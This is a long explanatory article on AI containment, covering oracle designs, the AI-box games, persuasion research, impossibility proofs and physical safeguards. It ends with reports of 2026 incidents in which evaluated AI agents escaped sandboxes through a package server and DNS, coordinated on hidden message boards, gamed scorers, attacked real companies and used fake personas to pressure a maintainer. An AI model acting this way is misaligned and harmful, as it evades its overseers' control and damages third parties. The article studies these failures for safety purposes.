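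The two researchers tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if the system hid its prediction. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, because investors and customers reacted to it. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its public predictions stayed wrong. For example, it would publicly predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, and the company would then earn 7.8.

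Making the Oracle safe here means accepting that error. An ordinary Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that prediction would cause the company to earn exactly 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions that allow such self-fulfilling predictions as the worst ones to put to a low-bandwidth Oracle, whose answers people always see.

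The counterfactual design works only for questions that an automatic system can score, and the AI must not be able to manipulate that system. If people want to know whether a medical treatment works, they have to commit to trying it whenever the system hides the prediction. When an answer is hidden, they also can't ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's reply. Like the sealed room, the design assumes that the AI pursues only the reward its designers specified.

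### The AI-box games

Most people who use an AI want to talk to it, and a conversation quickly exceeds any of these limits. At one bit per character, a rough figure for English, a 50-word message carries about 300 bits. We can't use the 2^*k* bound to show that such a message is safe, so we need evidence about how people respond to persuasion.

In 2002, Yudkowsky played two games in a private chat channel to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI, and the gatekeeper was a volunteer who was sure that nothing could persuade him to let it out. Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed to get out within the agreed time, which was at least two hours. He won both games. Armstrong puts his overall record at three releases in five attempts.

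The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky afterwards wrote a protocol for future players:

- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but can promise or threaten anything within the story.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but can refuse for any reason or for none.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A trick doesn't count, and neither does accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
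- The AI player decides the result of any test in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply supply one.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that readers could not dismiss the winning argument by saying it would not have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper took the game seriously or whether the AI player kept to the rules. In *shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes some onlookers who suspected that the games were fake and another who said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The protocol forbids that, but a real gatekeeper would be free to do it.

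Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI, and considers the AI's task much easier than most people assume. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another player describes letting the AI out. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, someone playing the AI recounts spending much of the game on the technical details of imaginary nanobots. The gatekeeper's engineers checked them, but under Yudkowsky's rules, releasing the nanobots into the atmosphere would not have counted as an escape.

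These games cast doubt on the claim that no one could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper to open the box, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often it would happen. Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers were not a random sample, because his stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. Even if the sample had been random, three releases out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players who write about their games afterwards may also be the ones with a surprising result. Yampolskiy called the experiments unscientific and said their design was meant to show that confinement is impossible.

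Some differences between the game and real containment also make it easier for the AI to win the game, while others make it harder. A gatekeeper who gives in loses only $10 and suffers mild embarrassment. A real one might endanger a great many people, so would probably be more stubborn. But the AI player is only human, has a few hours and can't offer a real bribe. A real AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to run its code or build its device, which the rules exclude.

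### What a large experiment measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides far better evidence on persuasion, though on less dramatic subjects. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political, as a baseline.

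| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for the second experiment and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' deficit, measured against the AI's results in the same experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

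Limiting the AI's output was more effective. Its replies had averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

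In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the baseline, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### How far this applies to a gatekeeper

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI. A gatekeeper would know that they were, and that the AI might be hostile. Knowing that it is an AI may help little, since the researchers cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. The experiments did not test the effect of warning people that the AI might be hostile. Someone who expects lies might check the claims or refuse to discuss certain subjects, and the participants had little reason to do either.

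Shifting opinions on a policy question by an average of 13 points also falls far short of getting someone to break a rule they were hired to enforce. But individual changes can be much larger than the average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. An AI that talks to many gatekeepers, or to one gatekeeper every day, also needs to succeed only once, so even a small chance of release in each conversation adds up.

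When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A rule that makes gatekeepers wait before acting might therefore protect them, but the researchers took no measurements after a day or a week, so the study does not show how long the wait would have to be. If the wait were too short, a release might be impossible to reverse by the time the gatekeeper had second thoughts.

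The result on message length is probably the most useful for someone designing a box. A cap of about 50 words and a delay of 90 seconds are easy to enforce, and they removed the AI's advantage over the best humans. The limited AI could still do harm, because it was about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points. A designer could also require the AI to convince a committee, a variant of the game that Yudkowsky suggested. This helps most if the members don't all fall for the same argument.

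### What an AI could learn from its inputs

An AI needs information about people before it can manipulate them, so a designer might also restrict what goes into the box. Armstrong considers this less useful than restricting the output. A superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question, and its operators cannot calculate how much each question reveals.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates the worry by putting humanity in the AI's place. People receive a binary message that seems to come from outside the universe. Statisticians, cryptographers and physicists look for patterns in it and find that groups of eight bits behave like brightness values in a picture. Physicists invent new theories to describe a universe that might have produced the message. At one point in the story, the message amounts to 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is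 less than many single photographs.

In the story, Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* challenges this. Newton's simpler theory explains the apple's fall just as well. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Relativistic corrections near the Earth's surface are smaller than one part in a billion, so they would change that distance by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect.

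Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have general relativity as one hypothesis among others, not that it would believe the theory. That claim is easier to defend, since a sufficiently capable mathematician might think of general relativity without seeing an apple. It is also less alarming, because an AI with a thousand candidate theories and no data to choose between them doesn't know which physics it could exploit.

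An AI can't deduce facts about people, such as an operator's name or fears, from first principles. It has to get them from its input, but it may not need much. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and a typed question of 200 characters carries roughly 200 bits. Most of those bits describe the problem rather than the person who typed it, though word choice and spelling can reveal a surprising amount. Restricting the input also comes too late for a present-day language model, which has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing before anyone puts it in a box. Chalmers's proposal to keep human texts away from the AI would require training a different kind of system.

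Limits on the output don't depend on keeping the AI ignorant. The 2^*k* bound already assumes that the AI has found the most harmful message available, so an AI that has learned everything about its operators still can't exceed it.

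## Whether any isolation could hold a superintelligence

Despite the 2^*k* bound, many people who have thought about boxing believe that a superintelligence could escape from any box. They may mean that for every box there is some AI capable enough to escape it, or that a single AI could escape every box. Only the second claim would make it pointless to build better boxes. If only the first is true, engineers can still respond to a more capable AI with a stricter box, at least until the box becomes too strict to be useful.

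### A proof based on the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s to have no general solution.

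The halting problem is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for many programs, but very hard for one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program would stop.

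No single method can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose such a method, *H*, existed. We could then write a program that reads the text of another program, uses *H* to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite. If we give our program its own text, it runs forever when *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops when *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

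Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has stopped, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no such checker.

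"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" calls a superintelligent machine "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The paper assumes that the machine can run any program a computer could run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. The strategy would then have to determine whether any given program will harm people, which no algorithm can do for every program, so the paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

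### What the proof leaves open

The conclusion depends heavily on that definition. An operator who never lets the machine act prevents all harm but also blocks harmless actions, and so does not "contain" the machine in this sense. The proof rules out only perfectly sorting harmful programs from harmless ones.

| Rule for the box | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Let every harmless program act and block every harmful one | Yes |
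| Let a program act only if it comes with a valid proof that it is harmless | No |
| Run any program for an hour, then erase it without reading the output | No |
| Run any program, but let out only answers from a short list of safe ones | No |

A rule that allows only programs proven harmless can block other harmless programs, but no one has to guess whether the programs it allows are harmless. Someone would still have to define harm formally, and Christiano ran into the same difficulty in defining friendliness.

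The proof also relies on isolation. Running *T* must not hurt anyone, because otherwise the new program might do harm even if *T* never stopped. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this step by noting that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's work, is isolated from the outside world. No real computer is isolated so perfectly, and how close one can get is an engineering question outside the theorem's scope.

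The proof also applies to ordinary software, such as the apps on a phone, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day. The researchers doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, because a machine that learns is harder to predict. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the halting problem being unsolvable.

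People can also solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, meaning one that has no general solution. The paper's example is the busy beaver, a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops. The record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody knew whether another program could beat it, because nobody had managed to analyse about 40 of the candidates. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none could. Five-state programs are far smaller than an AI, so this proof gives little hope of analysing a superintelligence the same way.

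Engineers already verify some software, such as train scheduling systems, by restricting what it can do. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for a superintelligence because they want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would require information about the whole world. This is a version of the argument from uselessness, and it doesn't apply to a machine that only searches for mathematical proofs.

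### Limits that apply to any attacker

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, the organisation behind the five security levels, propose treating a superintelligence as an extraordinarily capable but limited attacker. They hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible, but do not claim that anyone can build a perfect defence. They would base these safeguards on limits from computational complexity, information theory and the physical world.

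Computational complexity limits what an attacker can calculate in the time available. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer trying 10³⁰ keys a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried only about 4 × 10⁴⁷ of them. But nobody has proved that trying keys one by one is the fastest way to break the encryption, and a superintelligence might find a faster one.

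Information theory offers firmer limits, though they cover less. In a one-time pad, Alice shifts each letter of her message by a random amount that only she and Bob know, and they never reuse the shifts. If the encrypted message is QXR, one set of shifts would turn it back into YES, but every other three-letter word also has a set that would produce it, and all the sets are equally likely. An eavesdropper, however intelligent, can therefore learn only the length of the message.

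The physical limits on an AI depend on the equipment it can control. Barring undiscovered physics, an AI with no motors and no human helpers cannot plug in a cable. A designer can rely on these limits only if they know what equipment the AI can reach.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a hostile AI called AIvan that tries to read Alice's message to Bob. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, adding Faraday shielding, adopting encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad. Each defense requires AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy and makes it more likely to be noticed. This fits the risk-based standard of adequacy, since the aim is to make AIvan's success rare and slow.

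AIvan might also persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion can fail and that an attempt may expose the attacker, so defenders should require several people to act together. If five people all had to agree, and each had an independent 30% chance of giving in, AIvan would succeed about 0.24% of the time. If each person also had a 20% chance of reporting the attempt, the chance of at least one report would be 67%.

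The independence in this example matters more than the number of people. If there is a 5% chance that AIvan has found an argument that works on everyone, adding more people can't reduce the risk below 5%. We can't infer from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments how likely such an argument is.

### The reply that people have already beaten these safeguards

The RAND report is mainly about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence rather than keeping one in a box. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out a large advantage of this approach. Defences around a power station would still work if someone stole an AI, or downloaded an open one, and ran it without a box.

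The commentary nevertheless objects that people have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, got past an air gap. Attackers can defeat Faraday cages and cryptography by manipulating people, and they may need very little bandwidth to do so. The commentary considers the report clearly wrong to suggest that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

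If a person can get past a safeguard, a more capable AI with the same access can too. But Stuxnet probably reached Iran's air-gapped enrichment plant on USB drives that people carried in, so the plant still had an open channel. One-time pads have failed in a similar way. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had used parts of their pads twice, and the proof that the pads are unbreakable holds only if each part is used once.

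These examples don't disprove the limits, but they are reasons not to rely on safeguards that people already use. People have to make, deliver and destroy the pads without a mistake every time, and a superintelligence could wait for one lapse. The commentary expresses more hope about requiring several people to act together. It expresses uncertainty about whether this would make AIvan's chance of success "vanishingly small", as the report claims, but says such a result would be welcome.

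The report calls for people to keep re-evaluating their security, which could take years, but in some forecasts AI goes from human ability to far beyond it much faster. Defenders would also have to guard food, water, power stations, weapons and self-driving cars instead of a single box, and the AI could attack whichever they had protected least.

Failure would be hard to reverse. In a separate analysis, Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world. RAND has not settled on the optimistic hypothesis, and its *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

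### Taking away the queen and the rooks

People who think boxing is easier than its reputation suggests sometimes compare it to chess with a handicap. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, might beat an amateur a hundred times in a row even if it started each game without its queen. If it also started without its rooks, the same amateur might usually win. By the usual scoring of chess pieces, Stockfish would start with 30 points in the first match and 20 in the second, against the amateur's 39.

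Some chess positions are hopeless even for a perfect player. With few exceptions, a lone king loses to a king and queen if the stronger side plays correctly. Computers have checked every such position, so no future program will find a way out. A designer who could put an AI in a comparable position would not have to be cleverer than the AI to contain it. In such a position, the AI might start with no network connection, no robots, little knowledge of people and only a few bits of output.

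*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* concentrates on limiting what the AI knows. It predicts zero probability that an AI will learn virology from a dataset that contains none. The approach depends on carefully selected data and a sandbox that lets nothing in through side channels. The post suggests an improved version of WebAssembly, a format that web browsers use to run code in isolation, and predicts no loss of performance. If so, even selfish developers would have little reason to skip the sandbox.

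A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, supports part of this argument:

*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*)

Here *W* is some fact about the outside world, *X* is everything the AI has received, including its training data and its own code, and *Y* is anything it works out from *X*. *I* measures, in bits, how much information one quantity gives about another. The AI may find information in *X* that its designers missed, but reasoning can't add information about *W* that *X* doesn't contain. For example, if nothing in *X* depends on which of two people is on duty tonight, a superintelligence can do no better than its prior guess.

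But "zero" is too strong. Removing every virology textbook from the data still leaves some information about viruses, because chemistry and physics constrain how viruses can work. Even a collection of abstract engineering problems reveals something about the technology and interests of the people who chose it. A sandbox also depends on its hardware behaving as specified. And anyone who wants help with medicine will have to tell the AI about human bodies, which restores some of the information that was withheld.

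### Strategies that no human would find

An AI may be able to get out of a box through a kind of channel that the designer doesn't know about. An amateur playing chess against Stockfish doesn't have this problem. The amateur may overlook a good move, but knows the rules, and Stockfish can only make moves that they allow. Human testers can try every attack they know against a box and still miss one that would work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, identifies such superhuman strategies as the central challenge in blocking an AI's routes to power.

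The amateur would also have to win every game. An amateur with a 95% chance of winning each game has about a 92% chance of losing at least one of 50. The comparison therefore supports boxing only if the handicap is large enough to make even a single loss very unlikely.

Operators may not keep the handicap in place anyway. *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) makes no technical objection to boxing but argues that people are unlikely to use it well or even try. The post notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had already connected what appeared to be GPT-4 to the internet through Bing, and that free software let anyone easily give a model internet access and other tools. AI systems from several laboratories, all far short of superintelligence, have since attacked outside organisations on their own, as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports. These cases involve the boxes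 people have actually built, so they don't show whether the strictest possible box would hold.

A more fundamental objection is that humans may be unable to guard the box themselves. The forum post *option control* examines why discussions of AI alignment often assume that nobody can deny a superintelligence every route to takeover. It describes the strongest version of this assumption as the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent one from gaining a decisive advantage. If this hypothesis is right, the designers would need a second superintelligence to contain the first, and they would need to trust it as much as they would have liked to trust the first.

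*Right now, labs race because no one knows how* is more optimistic about guarding the box. In the comments, the author says that watching for the physical signs of a side channel is difficult engineering but not intractable, provided the supervisor is fast enough. The proposal applies only to systems that people build and run this way from the start. A supervisor can be fast without being intelligent, like the pressure sensors in the walls of the sealed room. But a sensor responds only to the signals its designers chose to measure, so they would again have to anticipate the AI's strategy.

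### Whether intelligence can replace a missing channel

The two sides disagree about whether there is a limit to how far intelligence can make up for missing channels. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs shows what a limit would look like. If the bank picked the four digits at random and nothing about them leaks, a superintelligence has the same 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing them as a child. Intelligence helps only when there is information to use, such as the owner's birthday, wear on the machine's keys, or what a bank employee is willing to reveal.

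We can state the disagreement in terms of *p*(*a*), the probability that an AI of ability *a* escapes from a particular box. Someone who thinks no box is strict enough expects *p*(*a*) to approach 1 for every box as *a* increases. Someone who thinks a box could hold a superintelligence expects at least one box to have a ceiling:

*p*(*a*) ≤ *p*ₘₐₓ < 1 for every *a*

The cash machine has a ceiling of 0.0003. To meet the risk-based standard, a box also needs a ceiling low enough for the harm at stake.

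Pessimists can accept the arithmetic of the cash machine but doubt that a real box resembles it, because a real box has hardware nobody fully understands, staff who make mistakes, and channels nobody has listed. Optimists need to show that the AI has too little information and too few physical means to use any channels that remain open, not that every unlisted channel is closed.

The optimists have the better argument when the box lets out almost nothing. An AI that runs for an hour on a shielded computer, with little knowledge of the world and no reader for its output, has hardly any means of escape, and the theorem about halting gives no reason to think it would find one. An AI has far more means of escape if people can hold long conversations with it and act on its advice, and nobody has shown that its probability of escaping has an upper limit below 1. Most of what people want from a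 superintelligence would require a box closer to the second kind.

Developers could test increasingly capable models against the same strict box. If more capable models stopped doing better, that would be some evidence of a limit. But results would also level off if every model so far had missed a channel that the next one would find. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on AISI's hardest cyber range gave no warning of GPT-6 Astra's success.

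## What failed when AI agents broke out in 2026

In 2026, several organisations learned by accident how well their isolation contained that year's AI models. In the three largest cases, a developer or an outside evaluator was measuring how well AI agents could hack, with the usual cyber filters switched off. Some of the agents then attacked real organisations.

Only some of these incidents are evidence of how strong isolation has to be. If the agents got past a barrier between them and the internet, we learn that they were capable enough to do so. If the connection was already open, getting out took no ability, so we learn only how readily they misused it.

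### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation tests whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had a separate sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the company's internal systems. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them send requests to an internal server that could fetch software packages from the internet. An agent that found the right flaw in this server could therefore get online through it.

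The agents first used the server to talk to one another. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they did not have to break into anything. Lampson's rule of total isolation would have forbidden this. OpenAI gave each run its own sandbox, but the notes stayed on the shared server.

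By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to stop them before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents misusing the server | Advised that the evaluation need not stop |
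| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the server, found after their traffic crashed it | Rebuilt the server, closed the known routes and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the attack |

OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting to work out what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that in early July the leaders handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board.

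Despite the repair, agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed, and they set up a new message board the same day. On 9 July two agents, working separately, each gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package server, using another previously unknown flaw. The block on direct connections was strong enough to stop this agent, but it didn't contain the agent because an easier route was open.

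Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using login credentials left exposed online and flaws they found in the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

On 19 July, agents also took control of part of OpenAI's internal research computing. Some of them were running on a different model and found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

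### What 1,200 agents could do together

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board.

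The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited in the required way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. The chance that an AI tries to escape therefore depends on the task and the time allowed as well as on the model.

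OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they broke into another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

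Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn from the results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. If agents can find a way to communicate, a designer who bases the isolation on tests of a single agent will underestimate what it has to contain.

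This evidence has some weaknesses. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their remit excluded the May incidents and OpenAI's own response, so the dates in the table depend on OpenAI's account.

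### A connection that Anthropic thought was closed

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, its competitor Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cyber evaluations in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs. Anthropic did not name the organisations, which had not detected the activity.

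All six runs used test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several laboratories. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet, and the attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

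In one evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran in about an hour. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and then broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

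The same contractor had a similar problem with an OpenAI model. In a post on evaluations by outside testers, OpenAI (2026) reports that the model attacked a real website whose name happened to match a fictional target's. It too had been told it was offline. This was a common-cause failure, since two laboratories relied on one contractor to keep the connection closed. Irregular acknowledged that "internet access was unintentionally made available", in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

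Anthropic's first review missed some runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

In the later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said Claude attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and its behaviour was reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model continued to attack. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

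The low rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, depends partly on how often a test gives a model both an open connection and a reason to use it. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

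Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is probably right, since the models used a connection that was already there. But the incidents don't show how strong the isolation would have needed to be if the models had tried to break it. In Anthropic's later tests, Mythos 5 was also the most willing of the models to leave its sandbox.

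### A connection that AISI left open

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so there was no internet isolation to fail. A virtual machine separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out of it.

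In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). We can't treat the runs as independent trials, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

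In the most serious attempt, which resembled an AI-box game with a real gatekeeper, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created several fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed the incident and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was dealing with real developers did not reliably stop it.

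AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It shut down the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself as it ran. The agents had no explicit instructions about what they could do on the internet, and some had faulty prompts that made the task look unsolvable within the rules. Those prompts don't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed to complete the task.

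### Disclosures from the autumn

According to Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training in September after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Lampson would have recognised this as a covert channel, since address lookups weren't designed to carry conversations. The agent got past its isolation about two months after OpenAI began repairing its research systems.

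OpenAI disclosed two more incidents in November. In one, an internal research model lost its permitted connection when a piece of network software failed. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model then wrote its own network code and probed nearby cloud services to try to get online. In the other, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The first incident was an attack on the model's isolation, whereas the second is evidence about what an agent might do with access it already has.

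An Anthropic case disclosed in October was milder. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip. The model had no isolation to break out of, because its task was to use live web pages.

Google's models also attacked live websites. Green mentions one case in which Google itself was running Gemini. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs ran about 40 agents that it identified as Gemini 4 Argon. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, andreyex.ru's Russian summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, says the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Epoch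 AI could not confirm which model they were using.

The experiment began with no isolation. The researchers' first restriction was to point the agents at a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and reconnected to it. When the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other routes.

### Careless engineering or outgrown sandboxes

People disagree about whether these incidents show that developers built their sandboxes badly or that ordinary sandboxes can no longer contain AI agents. The table lists the cases in which agents acted against outside systems or got past a restriction.

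| Case | What stood between the agents and the internet | The isolation was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | A sandbox, network controls and the package server | Beaten |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at Irregular | Nothing, though the laboratories believed otherwise | Misconfigured |
| AISI, July | Nothing, by choice | Never there |
| OpenAI, September | Restrictions that left address lookups available | Beaten |
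| Trajectory Labs, October | Nothing at first, then a copy of the website | Absent, then partly beaten |

The middle of this table gives some support to those who blame careless engineering. Industry critics blame many of the incidents on security lapses by the companies, according to the Associated Press. In *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) argues that in three of the four kinds of failure behind the headlines, the weak point was infrastructure that school districts' technology offices already manage.

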